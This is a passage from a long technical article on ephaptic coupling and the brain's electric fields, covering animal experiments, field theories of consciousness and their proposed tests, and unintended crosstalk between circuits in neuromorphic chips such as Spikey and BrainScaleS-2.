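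Fruit flies provide unusually direct evidence that the coupling is electrical. Small groups of olfactory neurons, often pairs, share the fluid inside each sensory hair on the antennae but form no synapses with each other. Chih-Ying Su, John Carlson and colleagues found in 2012 that when one neuron of a pair was responding steadily to an odour, a brief response in its partner inhibited it. This inhibition could alter the flies' behaviour towards odours. In 2019 Su's laboratory connected two separate hairs electrically by pushing a single tungsten electrode through both. Neurons in one hair then inhibited neurons in the other, and chemicals passing between the hairs could not explain this. The larger neuron in a pair generally had the stronger effect.

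Schlötter and colleagues offer a general reason why the end of an axon should have a stronger effect than its middle. A travelling impulse makes the voltage outside the axon go first positive and then negative, and the two phases largely cancel over time. At the end of an axon, the current inside can't flow any further, so the phases no longer balance. This also happens when two impulses travelling in opposite directions meet, because neither can pass through membrane that the other has just excited. Arvanitaki had already concluded that blocked impulses were the main source of ephaptic effects.

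The researchers used such collisions to imitate an axon ending. They laid an earthworm's nerve cord across a row of electrodes and stimulated a giant fibre at both ends. Single impulses travelled at 14.5 metres per second and produced a positive peak of 2.9 millivolts outside the fibre. Where two impulses met, the peak rose to 5.2 millivolts and most of the negative phase disappeared. By varying the delay between the two stimuli, they moved the collision along the cord and found that the stronger peak was about 3.8 millimetres wide.

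They then fitted a simplified model of an impulse to these measurements and used it to predict the effects at different kinds of axon ending. The model predicts excitation or inhibition depending on the target cell's position and shape, which agrees with the findings on basket and Purkinje cells. In the version that eLife published in January 2025, Schlötter and colleagues suggest that ephaptic coupling may be widespread at synaptic terminals, but this is still a prediction for most terminals. An earthworm's giant fibre is far larger than a typical terminal in the cortex, where currents can also spread through the surrounding fluid in more ways.

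These circuits leave little doubt that ephaptic coupling can affect how an animal's neurons process information. They give less support to theories of a brain-wide field, because the coupling is strong only where special anatomy confines the current to a small space. A basket cell's electrical effect on a Purkinje cell is almost confined to that cell, and a chip could imitate it with one fast inhibitory wire. The broad fields of the cortex are closer to field-level coupling, but their effect on any one neuron is much weaker.

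### Measuring the effect in an intact brain

Neurons in living animals respond to weak fields applied from outside. *Transcranial alternating current stimulation entrains alpha oscillations by preferential phase synchronization* reports entrainment in ferrets at less than 0.5 V/m. In *Neuronal effects of epicranial current stimulation in macaque cortex* (2025), entrainment grew with field strength when the stimulation was unfocused, but not overall when it was focused. These results suggest that sensitivity to weak fields is not limited to brain slices. But an applied field adds to the endogenous one, so these experiments do not show what neurons would do without the endogenous field.

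In an intact brain, the synaptic currents that produce much of the field also drive the neurons in it, so spikes would follow a rhythm in the local field potential even if ephaptic coupling had no effect. Researchers could separate synaptic from ephaptic effects by blocking the synapses onto a single neuron, or a small patch of tissue, while the surrounding brain continues its normal rhythm. They could keep the neuron firing with a steady injected current, and use electrodes inside and just outside it to measure the voltage across its membrane and the field that reached it. They could then compare any remaining tendency to fire at one phase of the rhythm with the slice results.

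Based roughly on the 2011 experiments, a spike in such a test should be about a quarter more likely at the best phase of a slow 1 to 1.5 V/m oscillation than at the worst. Detecting this bias would take around 2,000 spikes, or about ten minutes of recording at three spikes a second. Researchers would need to repeat the test in many cells, including interneurons, and during theta and gamma rhythms as well as slow ones. If the bias were absent during gamma, the ephaptic part of McFadden's explanation of awareness would have to rely on slower rhythms or on a few very sensitive cells.

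Researchers would also need to rule out potassium. Extra potassium depolarises neurons whichever way they point, whereas an electric field has opposite effects at the two ends of a cell. Recording at both ends of a pyramidal cell, with a potassium-sensitive electrode nearby, would help tell the two apart.

Even precise measurements in single cells would not show how much the network amplifies the field's effect. To measure that, researchers would need a field clamp that worked in a living brain and cancelled the endogenous field across a patch of cortex for short, unpredictable periods. Because the electrodes might disturb neurons for other reasons, they could apply equally strong fields unrelated to the brain's activity as a control. Changes in spiking during the first few milliseconds of cancellation would show the field's direct effect, before synapses had time to spread it. Any growth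 in the difference over the following cycles would show how much the network amplifies that effect.

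## Whether cognition and awareness depend on the brain's fields

A field could shift the timing of many spikes without changing what an animal perceives, remembers or feels. To show that cognition depends on the brain's own fields, researchers would have to alter those fields and see perception or behaviour change as a result. Two laboratories tried this in the 1950s, but their animals still saw much as before. Hunt and MacIver say that the earlier study marginalised field theories for decades.

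### Metal and mica in the visual cortex

Both laboratories were testing a theory by Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, which studied how people perceive organised wholes. Köhler thought that brain processes share the structure of the experiences that accompany them. Henle (1984), in *A rejoinder to Pribram*, calls this a functional isomorphism. For example, if two dots look like a pair, the corresponding brain processes should interact as a pair. Köhler proposed that the processes behind the shapes people see were electric currents that spread through the visual cortex as they would through any continuous conductor.

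Metal in the cortex should short-circuit the currents Köhler postulated and distort what the animal sees. In 1951 Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes put strips of gold foil and gold pins in the visual cortex of monkeys. Hunt and MacIver report that the three researchers found no disruption of vision and concluded that the currents were "not an important factor in cerebral integration".

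Lashley found Köhler's theory acceptable in principle. Berlucchi and Marzi (2024), in *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*, report that Lashley doubted the importance of specific synaptic connections and thought neighbouring neurons interacted mostly by other means. Roger Sperry, who had worked under Lashley, did not accept Köhler's theory and tested it in cats.

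Sperry's group filled the cats' visual cortex with tantalum wires and left them there for months. The wires had no measurable effect on any visual reaction, including difficult pattern discriminations that the cats had already learned. The group also inserted vertical plates of mica, an insulator, to block the currents. Some of these cats did worse, but control experiments linked the impairment to tissue damage from the plates, not to their insulating properties.

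Sperry also sliced the visual cortex with crisscrossing cuts. In one cat he made the cuts as close together as possible, and four weeks later it performed only slightly worse than it had before. He had already made similar cuts in the area that controls the arm in monkeys. *Horizontal Intracortical Organization in the Cerebral Control of Limb Movement* describes these cuts as about 2.4 millimetres apart and running through the depth of the cortex. A week later he could detect no loss of movement, whereas monkeys that had lost the whole area had a severely paralysed arm for a month or more. He concluded that distant points in the cortex communicate almost entirely through axons that loop down through the white matter, which the cuts had spared.

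### How much the inserts changed the field

MacIver (2022), in *Consciousness and inward electromagnetic field interactions*, argues that these experiments disturbed the wrong part of the field. He reasons that more current flows inward from the cortex than outward because the skull resists current. He proposes that the inward currents overlap and concentrate near the centre of the brain, where they produce stronger fields and influence neurons more, and that metal on the surface would hardly affect these deeper fields. As evidence, he cites recordings in which electrodes deep in the brain picked up signals at least as large as those at the surface.

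This argument has several weaknesses. The field of a cortical source is strongest near that source, not at the centre of the brain, and large signals deep in the brain may come from neurons there. MacIver also groups Sperry's wires with surface shields, although the wires ran through the cortex. In a later review, he and Hunt write that quasi-static fields are not directed inward or outward. They argue instead that Lashley's surface-level disruption failed because the fields permeate the whole tissue.

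The boundary between metal and tissue fluid gives a better reason to doubt that the metal did much. Electrons carry current in the metal and ions carry it in the fluid, so at small voltages the boundary behaves mainly like a capacitor and blocks steady current. A smooth metal surface typically has a capacitance of about 20 microfarads per square centimetre. With that capacitance, a pin 2 millimetres long and 0.1 millimetres thick, lying along the field in grey matter with a conductivity of 0.40 S/m, would carry only about 6 percent as much current at 1 hertz as the tissue it displaced, so it would act more like a thin insulator than a short circuit. At 100 hertz it would carry about six times as much as that tissue, but a column of cortex only a quarter of a millimetre wide would carry the same current.

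Sperry meant his wires to short-circuit steady currents, the kind this boundary blocks best. Tantalum was a particularly poor choice because it grows a thin insulating layer of oxide. Scar tissue may have further reduced the wires' ability to short-circuit currents. Ye, Hendee and colleagues (2022), in *Neuron matters*, report that a fibrous sheath forms around electrodes implanted in the brain and that the impedance (the opposition to current) rises for weeks after surgery.

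Another problem is that gold foil lying flat on the cortex changes the field of the pyramidal cells very little. That field runs mostly at right angles to the cortical surface, so the foil lies along a surface of nearly equal potential. The knife cuts were not good barriers either, because they filled with blood, which conducts electricity at least as well as grey matter.

The mica plates are the strongest evidence against Köhler, because mica blocks current. Vertical plates obstruct the sideways currents through the cortex that his theory required, although some current could still pass around their edges. The plates stand parallel to the field along the pyramidal cells, however, and would leave most of it intact. The experiments therefore count against Köhler's theory but provide little evidence about ephaptic coupling or the theories of McFadden and Pockett. They also tested only behaviour,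 so if Pockett is right that the conscious field has no effects, a cat could have lost some of its visual experience and still chosen the correct pattern.

### Reconstructing a field during a memory task

Much of the recent evidence comes from recordings. MacIver plots human EEG signals as clouds of points in three dimensions. The clouds are roughly spherical when people are awake, flatten when an anaesthetic makes them unconscious, and become round again as they recover. This may be a useful measure of anaesthesia. But anaesthetics act on neurons and synapses, whose currents produce the EEG, so the clouds would change shape in the same way even if the field had no effect.

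Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller have tried to show that the field influences the neurons. For *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation* (2023), they reanalysed recordings from two macaques that had learned a delayed-saccade task. A target appeared at one of six positions around a circle. The monkey had to remember the position for 750 milliseconds and then move its eyes there for a reward. Arrays of 32 electrodes recorded the local field potential in two connected areas that help control eye movements, the frontal eye field and the supplementary eye field.

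The electrodes measured voltages at single points, not the full electric field, so Pinotsis and Miller calculated the field with two models. One describes how the average membrane voltage V changes at each place in a group of neurons:

dV/dt = −V/τ + K ∗ f(V) + U

Here τ sets how quickly the voltage returns to rest, f converts voltage into a firing rate, K gives how strongly places are connected, and U is random input. The symbol ∗ means that the model adds up the input from every place. Pinotsis and Miller estimated K from the recordings for each remembered position. They simplified the patch of cortex to a line of electrodes. In earlier tests, the model explained more than 40 percent of the variance in the data.

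The other model treats the pyramidal cells as parallel cylinders in a conducting fluid. It calculates the extracellular potential from the membrane voltage, and the slope of that potential gives the electric field. Pinotsis and Miller had used this method on a single brain area in 2022. They found that the calculated field differed between remembered positions and was more stable than the neural activity, and they suggested that fields act as "guard rails" that constrain the variable activity.

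The 2023 study tested whether the field guides the neurons. Pinotsis and Miller began with synergetics, a theory of how complex systems organise themselves, in which slowly changing quantities control fast ones. Applied to their equations, it predicted that the field would control neural activity. They then used three statistical methods:

- Bayesian model comparison asks which of two models explains the data better, after allowing for their complexity. The alternative here was an "ephaptic model" that replaces f(V) with f(V + Vₑ), where Vₑ is the extracellular potential at the membrane.
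- Granger causality asks whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another signal beyond what that other signal's own past provides.
- Representational similarity analysis asks whether two signals group the remembered positions in the same way.

Pinotsis and Miller report that the results supported ephaptic coupling at all the recording sites, with the field controlling the neurons and "not the other way around". They conclude that fields help form the networks that hold a memory across several brain areas. They argue that because the two areas exchange information through their anatomical connections, ephaptic coupling in one will lead to ephaptic coupling in the other. This does not require one area's field to reach the other directly.

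In another paper that year, Pinotsis, Gene Fridman and Miller extended the idea to the inside of the cell. They proposed the cytoelectric coupling hypothesis, that the brain's fields affect the cytoskeleton, the protein scaffolding that gives a neuron its shape, and tune it to process information more efficiently. Brief electrical activity could then leave a lasting structural trace. The recordings from the eye-movement task do not test this hypothesis because they include no measurements of the cytoskeleton.

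### Why a calculated field cannot show that it acts

In the models, the membrane voltages completely determine the field. A field calculated this way contains no measurement independent of the neural activity, so its statistical relations with that activity are hard to interpret.

Its stability, for instance, could come from averaging. Suppose 16 sites carry the same memory signal, each with independent noise that has four times the signal's variance. Activity at a single site would correlate at 0.2 from one trial to the next, while the average over all 16 sites would correlate at 0.8. An extracellular potential blends the activity of neighbouring cells in a similar way, so it should often be more stable than the activity of single cells, even if it has no effect on them.

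Averaging can also make Granger causality tests misleading. The mean temperature across a city's thermometers may predict the next reading of one unreliable thermometer better than that thermometer's own past readings do, even though the mean does not cause the reading. Similarly, a smooth field may help predict noisy neural activity because it gives a cleaner estimate of the whole population's activity.

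The model comparison has a different weakness. Local field potentials are extracellular potentials, so a model with an added extracellular term may fit them better because it describes the measurement better. The added term might also compensate for synaptic connections that the original model represented badly. To rule this out, Pinotsis and Miller would need to compare the ephaptic model with models that have equally flexible synaptic terms.

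The argument from synergetics holds only if the field changes more slowly than the activity it controls. A quasi-static field can change more slowly than the activity of any single neuron, because it sums the activity of many neurons, but it cannot lag behind that sum. If the total activity is stable, synapses could be keeping it stable.

Jalaldoust and Zabeh (2025), in *A Causal Formulation of Spike-Wave Duality*, imagine a researcher who finds that brain waves and behaviour vary together. Some unrecorded factor, such as the firing of other neurons, might cause both. Even if waves and recorded spikes together predict behaviour better than the spikes alone, the waves may only carry information about spikes that the electrodes missed. No amount of passive recording can rule this out without further causal assumptions.

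They define a causal effect by what happens when someone sets the waves from outside. If P(B) is the probability of each behaviour under normal conditions and P(B; do(W)) is its probability after the intervention, a difference between the two shows that the waves affect behaviour. The effect may pass entirely through spikes and still count as causal. This matters for ephaptic coupling because it could affect behaviour only by changing what neurons do.

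Pinotsis and Miller do make assumptions about causes, since their ephaptic model specifies how the field acts on the neurons. But the study was meant to establish whether the field acts that way in the living brain. The findings are compatible with a field that supports memory and give a reason to test for one. Hunt and MacIver overstate the findings when they say the study demonstrated a causal role for the field.

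### Weak currents through the scalp

Stimulation through the scalp manipulates the field, which the memory study did not do. Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) applies a steady current, and transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) applies an oscillating one. Both typically use one or two milliamperes. tDCS fields of 0.4 to 0.8 V/m can reportedly change behaviour and cognition, which Hunt and MacIver count as independent support for ephaptic coupling.

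Researchers disagree about whether enough of the current reaches the brain. In 2018 Mihály Vöröslakos, György Buzsáki and colleagues reported from experiments on rats and human cadavers that skin, soft tissue and skull divert about 75 percent of the current. In living rats, only fields of at least 1 V/m affected spiking immediately. The usual human doses produce weaker fields, although the ferret experiments described earlier found entrainment below 0.5 V/m. Weak fields might also have effects that build up over minutes, which measurements of immediate changes in spiking would miss.

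The current is much stronger in the skin, where it stimulates nerves and often causes tingling. Boateng Asamoah, Myles Mc Laughlin and colleagues showed in 2019 that rhythmic signals from these nerves can account for reported effects of tACS on the motor system. They left open whether this also explains effects on memory and other functions. In 2020 Pedro Vieira, Christopher Pack and colleagues numbed the skin of monkeys with anaesthetic cream and found that tACS still entrained neurons in the brain. Skin nerves therefore do not explain every effect, but a human study that does not control for them provides little evidence about fields in the brain.

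Even a direct effect on the brain can be hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues note that repeated magnetic pulses over the visual cortex made it more excitable in people who have migraine with aura, but less excitable in other people. So the same intervention can have opposite effects depending on the state of the neurons. If a current improves someone's memory, it may have changed a region's general excitability without imitating anything the brain's own field normally does.

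Scalp stimulation adds to the brain's own field rather than removing it, so it is only indirect evidence that cognition depends on that field.

Applying an electric field to the brain also creates a problem for theories that identify experience with the brain's field. At 0.4 to 0.8 V/m, the applied field is a substantial fraction of the neocortex's own field during slow oscillations. If experience is a pattern in the total field, adding to the field should alter experience directly, whether or not the neurons respond. Yet people usually notice little besides tingling and, when the current passes near the eyes, flickering lights that come mainly from the retina. Field theorists could reply that a broad, smooth field leaves the patterns that make up experience intact, but they would then need to specify those patterns well enough for an experiment to alter them.

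### Experiments that could decide

Strupp (2024) supports a field theory in *A new variant of the electromagnetic field theory of consciousness*, but he too regards the field's decisive role as not yet clearly demonstrated. The most direct test would be to cancel the field. Percy and colleagues describe a protocol from Pockett that would use extracellular voltage clamps, which hold the voltage in the fluid around neurons at a chosen level, to cancel local field potentials without disrupting the neurons' firing. If Pockett's theory is right, an experience that depends on the cancelled pattern should disappear.

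No set of electrodes could cancel the field completely, because that would require an equal and opposite current at every patch of membrane. A realistic clamp could flatten only variations that span perhaps a few tenths of a millimetre or more. This might be enough to test Pockett's theory, in which the conscious field pattern spans the layers of the cortex, but not Hales's, in which fields down to the nanometre scale contribute to consciousness.

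Pockett's protocol also has the same problem as Chalmers's switching experiment. If the clamp leaves all neural firing unchanged, the subject's report would stay the same whether or not Pockett's theory is right. If the report did change, that would show the clamp had altered neural activity.

McFadden's theory is easier to test because, in it, the conscious field influences neurons. Experimenters could cancel the field with the field clamp described earlier, leave the neurons free to respond, and apply an unrelated field as the control. According to McFadden, cancelling the field should impair tasks that require awareness more than well-practised tasks that do not. If precise cancellation impaired conscious tasks and the control did not, the endogenous field would very probably contribute to those tasks. A functionalist could accept this result but say that the field matters only through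 its effects on neurons.

The same method could test Pinotsis and Miller's proposal about memory. Researchers could cancel the electric field in a monkey's frontal eye field during the 750-millisecond delay. If the field normally constrains the activity representing the target, that activity should drift more than usual and the monkey should more often look towards a neighbouring position. If the cancellation worked and neither happened, this would be strong evidence that the memory does not need the broad field in that area.

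Joachim Keppler has a very different theory. He thinks that consciousness arises when the brain interacts with the zero-point field, the electromagnetic field in its lowest possible energy state, which quantum physics says still fluctuates. Percy and colleagues describe his proposed test, which would enclose an array of microcolumns in thin, perfectly conducting plates in the somatosensory cortex, the area that processes touch. Microcolumns are narrow vertical groups of neurons about 30 micrometres across. The plates are meant to prevent glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, from interacting with the zero-point field while neural activity continues. If he is right, the person should then feel nothing when someone touches the corresponding part of the body.

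Plates probably could not surround living microcolumns without cutting axons and blood vessels, and Sperry's experience with mica shows that such damage could easily produce a misleading result. Metal plates would also disturb ordinary electric fields, especially fast ones, so a loss of sensation would not be specific evidence for a role of the zero-point field. Insulating plates of the same shape would help control for the surgical damage. Keppler's test shares a problem with Pockett's, because a person whose neural activity was unchanged would still report the touch. In Percy and colleagues' summary of his theory, however, the interaction affects neural activity, so the plates should change it.

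Percy and colleagues also suggest less invasive tests that look for links between fields and the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions. On McFadden's theory, the field in the motor cortex should become strong enough to influence neurons during the 200 milliseconds before a person freely moves a finger. When someone imagines a red apple, ephaptic effects should appear in visual and other areas. Playing a demanding video game should produce more of these effects than mind-wandering does. Some of these measurements might be possible in patients who already have electrodes in their brains to treat epilepsy.

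The finger test would not distinguish McFadden's theory from its rivals. Neural activity in motor areas builds up before a voluntary movement, and the synaptic currents involved would strengthen the field even if the field had no influence on neurons. The comparison with mind-wandering is a stronger test of the theory. The alpha rhythm over the visual cortex is typically strongest when people relax with their eyes closed and weakens when they concentrate on something visual. If measurements across the cortex showed that the field influences neurons more during idle moments than during deliberate choices, McFadden would struggle to explain why the choices feel more conscious.

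## Unintended electrical coupling inside neuromorphic chips

Designers of neuromorphic chips rarely try to reproduce ephaptic coupling. In *Exploring the potential of brain-inspired computing*, a thesis on Heidelberg University's mixed-signal Spikey chip, Pfeil (2015) leaves out gap junctions and other non-synaptic interactions, treating any computational benefit from them as secondary. But circuits packed onto one piece of silicon disturb each other anyway through crosstalk, the unwanted transfer of a signal from one circuit to another. If crosstalk alters the timing of silicon neurons' spikes, a chip may already have an accidental counterpart of ephaptic coupling.

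### How signals leak between circuits

Two wires with an insulator between them form a small capacitor. The voltage on one wire moves charge on the other only while it is changing. In a mixed-signal chip, this coupling is most likely where digital spikes reach the analog synapses. *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020) describes a digital bus in the BrainScaleS chips that distributes spikes across an array of analog circuits called synapse drivers. Abrupt digital signals therefore pass close to sensitive analog voltages.

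Crosstalk can also travel through the substrate, the silicon slab under the transistors. A switching transistor injects a brief current into the slab, which spreads and raises the voltage under other transistors, slightly changing how well they conduct. This route is the most like volume conduction in the brain. Because the current enters at the surface and can only spread downwards and sideways, the potential in a uniform slab is I/(2πσr), twice the value in a medium that extends in every direction. With a conductivity of 10 S/m, which is typical of lightly doped silicon, a current of 10 microamperes raises the potential 100 micrometres away by about 1.6 millivolts. Many chips have a much more conductive layer deeper down, which carries disturbances across the chip, so distance matters less.

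Circuits that share a supply line also affect each other. The line has some resistance, so when one circuit draws more current, the voltage drops for the others. The drops add up and are larger for circuits further along the line.

### What one digital edge does to a silicon neuron

The effect of stray capacitance on a neuron's membrane voltage depends on a ratio. If a nearby wire changes by a voltage V, the coupling capacitance is Cc and the neuron's membrane capacitance is Cm, the membrane voltage changes by

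ΔV = V·Cc/(Cc + Cm)

The neuron circuit in *Scaling mixed-signal neuromorphic processors to 28 nm FD-SOI technologies* (2019) has a membrane capacitance of 1 picofarad. If a wire switching from 0 to 1.8 volts were coupled to such a membrane through 1 femtofarad, a thousandth of the membrane capacitance, the membrane voltage would rise by about 1.8 millivolts.

Many analog neurons use transistors in the subthreshold range, where the current is tiny and grows exponentially with the gate voltage. The current grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, each time the gate voltage rises by ηV_T. V_T, the thermal voltage, is about 26 millivolts at room temperature, and η is a property of the transistor, typically around 1.4. Raising the gate voltage by 1.8 millivolts therefore increases the current by about 5 percent.

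The same 1.8-millivolt rise could also shift a spike, but it usually has hardly any effect unless the neuron reaches threshold during the digital pulse. The pulse usually ends within nanoseconds, and its falling edge removes the added voltage. If that voltage remained, it would bring the next spike forward by 0.9 milliseconds, because a net current of 2 picoamperes charges 1 picofarad at 2 millivolts per millisecond. These neurons use currents of a few picoamperes so that they can follow natural signals, such as speech, that change over milliseconds.

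Crosstalk disturbs a node more when the node's capacitance is small. If the same wire coupled to a node with only 10 femtofarads, the node's voltage would jump by about 160 millivolts, enough to multiply a subthreshold current by 90. Larger capacitors give more protection but take up more space. At the density given in the 28-nanometre design, 1 picofarad needs about 56 square micrometres, although designers can place the capacitor above the neuron's transistors.

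### Why stronger fields would not help

Electric fields inside a chip can be millions of times stronger than the brain's endogenous field. One volt across 100 nanometres of insulation produces a field of 10 million V/m, while the brain's field is a few V/m.

The brain also has very strong fields. A resting neuron has about 70 millivolts across a membrane about 5 nanometres thick, so the field inside the membrane is around 14 million V/m. But ephaptic coupling depends on the much weaker field in the fluid outside, which extends past many cells. On a chip, most field lines end on the nearest conductor, often less than a micrometre away. Raising the voltage would strengthen the field in these gaps but would not give distant neurons a shared medium.

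### Crosstalk in working chips

*Neuroscientific Modeling with a Mixed-Signal VLSI Hardware System* (Brüderle, 2009) contains the most detailed account of crosstalk in this family of chips. Brüderle tested early versions of the Spikey chip, which has 384 neurons and runs about 100,000 times faster than biological neurons.

The strongest coupling Brüderle found was through a shared voltage. When an excitatory synapse on this chip is active, it connects the neuron's membrane to a fixed voltage, the excitatory reversal potential, which pulls the membrane towards threshold. Voltage generators on the chip supply this potential to many neurons. Brüderle sent five simultaneous spikes to one neuron and measured the response, then repeated the test while a second neuron received 160 excitatory and 40 inhibitory spike trains. The first neuron's response became much smaller, although the two neurons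 had no intended connection. He writes that the most probable cause is that the second neuron drew so much current that the shared voltage fell. The effect grew as more neurons drew current, and adjusting the generators did not fix it. Brüderle considered it fatal for many of the chip's possible applications, because nobody could set the strength of an excitatory synapse reliably.

Signals from the digital part of the chip had much smaller effects. When Brüderle analysed the frequencies in an idle neuron's membrane voltage, he found peaks at 100, 200 and 300 megahertz, which match the chip's 100-megahertz clock. The 100-megahertz peaks disappeared when he switched off the power. In another recording, nine small spikes appeared on the voltage while the chip updated nine of its settings. The neuron's firing did not seem to change, so he suspected the disturbance was in the readout circuits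 and not in the membrane.

Brüderle also averaged 100,000 responses to an incoming spike and saw a small peak just before the synaptic response began. Digital activity caused this peak as the spike arrived. Its timing resembles that of the early electrical inhibition of Purkinje cells, but the peak may exist only in the recording.

*Evaluation of the Calix Calibration and the CapMem Crosstalk* (Hinterding, 2024) measured crosstalk between the stored settings of different neurons in the newer BrainScaleS-2. The chip has 512 neurons in four groups of 128, and each group has its own analog memory for the voltages and currents that control its neurons. When many memory cells in a group hold the same digital value, the voltages and currents they produce change. Hinterding stored a value of 10 for one neuron's membrane time constant, which determines how fast its voltage decays. The time constant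 shifted by 75 microseconds when the other 127 neurons had the same value instead of random ones. The standard target for the time constant in her calibration tests was 10 microseconds.

Such extreme settings are unlikely in practice. In the default calibration, at most 19 cells in the group she examined shared a value, excluding those set to zero. When about 20 cells shared a value, the time constant changed by at most 20 percent.

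The time constant of the neuron set to 10 also shifted when the other neurons were set to 9 or 8, but not when they were set to 11. The memory generates its outputs from a shared voltage ramp, so one plausible explanation is that cells with the same or slightly lower values disturb the ramp just before the neuron's own cell uses it. In that case, the effect would depend on how close the stored values are rather than on the distance between neurons on the chip. Hinterding compared neurons at four positions, using a different setting, and found no significant difference between them.

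Wire layout does matter in a different kind of analog hardware. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) examines arrays of floating-gate transistors, which store each connection weight as trapped charge. A voltage on a cell's supply wire partly turns the transistor on through capacitance, and a neighbouring wire can change the strength of this coupling. In the measurements, crosstalk reduced the effective weights by an amount that depended on the layout. The researchers' hardware model includes this reduction and the voltage drop along the wires.

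No comparable crosstalk measurements seem to be available for Stanford University's Neurogrid or for the DYNAP chips from Zurich. Neurogrid would be worth testing because all 65,536 neurons on each chip share the same 61 graded and 18 on-or-off settings, according to Stanford's *The Core*. If common wires distribute those settings, a disturbance on one wire could affect every neuron on the chip. Researchers would first have to turn off the local analog wires that, according to Stanford's *The Board*, are designed to spread signals between neighbouring neurons.

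### How engineers suppress crosstalk

To protect a circuit from currents in the substrate, designers can surround it with a guard ring, a strip of heavily doped silicon connected to ground or the supply. The ring gives stray current a low-resistance path out of the substrate before it reaches the circuit, whereas the dense cap around a Mauthner cell's axon makes it harder for current to escape. Designers can also place sensitive transistors in a separate well, a pocket of silicon with the opposite doping to the substrate. The well's boundary blocks steady currents, but fast signals can still pass through its capacitance.

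Grounded metal between two wires shields them from each other, and separate supply lines keep sudden digital currents away from analog circuits. Brüderle recommended more shielding for future versions of his chip.

Another approach is differential signaling, in which a circuit represents a value as the difference between the voltages on two wires, so a disturbance that raises both by the same amount cancels. The neuron in *Mean Field Approach for Configuring Population Dynamics on a Biohybrid Neuromorphic System* (2019) has a differential membrane potential. A shared field would have little effect on such a neuron unless it changed the voltage on one wire more than the other.

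Calibration mostly compensates for small manufacturing differences between supposedly identical circuits, rather than for crosstalk. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) describes how the operators of the first BrainScaleS system adjusted each neuron's leak current to bring its membrane time constant closer to the target. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) explains that the many adjustable settings of BrainScaleS-2 serve the same purpose. Calibration can also compensate for crosstalk that stays constant. For example, the standard software for BrainScaleS-2 adds small random offsets to the initial settings so that fewer memory cells share a value. Hinterding also tried a slower ramp, which reduced the crosstalk but changed the time constant, so the chip would need a new calibration.

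A fixed correction cannot remove coupling that changes with the neurons' activity. The drop in reversal potential on Brüderle's chip depended on how much excitatory input the whole network was receiving at that moment. This dependence on activity made the effect a serious fault for modellers, and also makes it resemble ephaptic coupling.

### Why digital chips erase small disturbances

A digital circuit treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1. If crosstalk raises a 0 by 50 millivolts, the next gate still reads it as 0 and outputs a clean 0. The largest disturbance a gate can tolerate is its noise margin. Smaller disturbances do not change the neuron's stored voltage, however many other neurons are active.

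Crosstalk above the limit causes an error. Depending on which bit flips, the error might change a neuron's voltage by a large amount or send a spike to the wrong address. Crosstalk can also delay a digital signal slightly, but in a clocked chip the delay has no effect as long as the signal arrives before the next clock tick. A chip such as Loihi 2 therefore has no equivalent of the small fields in the brain that make a neuron slightly more likely to fire.

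Analog neurons do not restore their voltages to fixed levels as digital circuits do, so small disturbances can affect them. But in *Reliability of Event Timing in Silicon Neurons*, Kirby, Ribar and Sepulchre (2021) showed that noisy, variable analog neurons can still transmit single spikes and bursts reliably. Crosstalk could therefore occur in an analog network and have little effect on what the network does.

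### Crosstalk and the four conditions

None of the measured cases clearly meets all four conditions for field-level coupling.

| Coupling | Shared medium | Sums activity | Depends on position | Feeds back on neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling reversal potential in early Spikey chips | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Likely in a connected network |
| Shared settings memory in BrainScaleS-2 | Yes | No, it combines stored settings | Not in the neurons tested | No, because spikes do not change the settings |
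| Wires in floating-gate arrays | Yes | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |
| Digital signals on Spikey's membrane recordings | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | No effect on firing seen |

The falling reversal potential comes closest. In a network whose neurons excite each other, more activity would weaken every excitatory synapse that uses the shared voltage, which would then reduce the activity. The effect on a neuron's input is also large, unlike the brain's ephaptic effect. But if the generator is overloaded, as Brüderle thought, all the neurons it supplies should be affected about equally, wherever they are. The coupling would then resemble the common wire in a winner-take-all circuit, which does not meet the position condition. The resistance of the supply lines might make the effect depend somewhat on position, but he did not measure this.

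The substrate should meet the position condition more easily, but the neurons' currents are probably too small. If 10,000 subthreshold neurons each put 5 picoamperes into the silicon at the same point, they would raise the voltage 100 micrometres away by about 8 microvolts, at the conductivity used earlier. That is well below the random thermal noise on a 1-picofarad capacitor, which is about 64 microvolts. The estimate also overstates the effect, because most of a neuron's current returns through wires. Any noticeable coupling through the substrate would therefore have to come from the digital circuits that carry the spikes, which switch much larger currents.

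### A test for synchrony through crosstalk

No published work appears to show crosstalk synchronising silicon neurons or being used in a neuromorphic chip. *Control of the Correlation of Spontaneous Neuron Activity* (2017) reports related simulations, but in these the researchers deliberately inject noise into neurons joined by ordinary synapses. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, which McFadden cites in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, may have used stray coupling, but it was on a reconfigurable digital chip with no silicon neurons.

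Researchers could look for such an effect on BrainScaleS-2 by choosing two groups of neurons, disabling every synapse between them, and using a steady current to make the second group fire regularly. They would then make the first group fire together in a rhythm and test whether that rhythm entrains the second group. The chip runs about a thousand times faster than the brain, so collecting the 2,000 or so spikes needed to detect a 25 percent bias would take less than a second. Detecting a 2.5 percent bias would take about a hundred times as many spikes, or roughly a minute of recording.

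The researchers would have to measure timing against the first group's rhythm rather than the digital clock, because the clock reaches the whole chip and could align neurons that do not influence each other. They would also need to send the same digital spike traffic while the first group's analog neurons were silent. If the second group still followed the rhythm, the influence would be coming from the digital circuits. Brüderle's chip sometimes reported spikes from neurons whose membrane voltage had not moved, so the researchers should also check a sample of the digital spikes against direct voltage recordings.

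If the effect persisted under these controls, researchers could vary the size of the first group to test whether the neurons' influences add up, and vary the distance between the groups to test whether position matters. They could also let both groups fire freely at slightly different rates. If the groups synchronized, and did so less when one was on a separate chip, crosstalk would be feeding back on the neurons that produced it.

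## Resistive grids as a substitute for current spread in tissue

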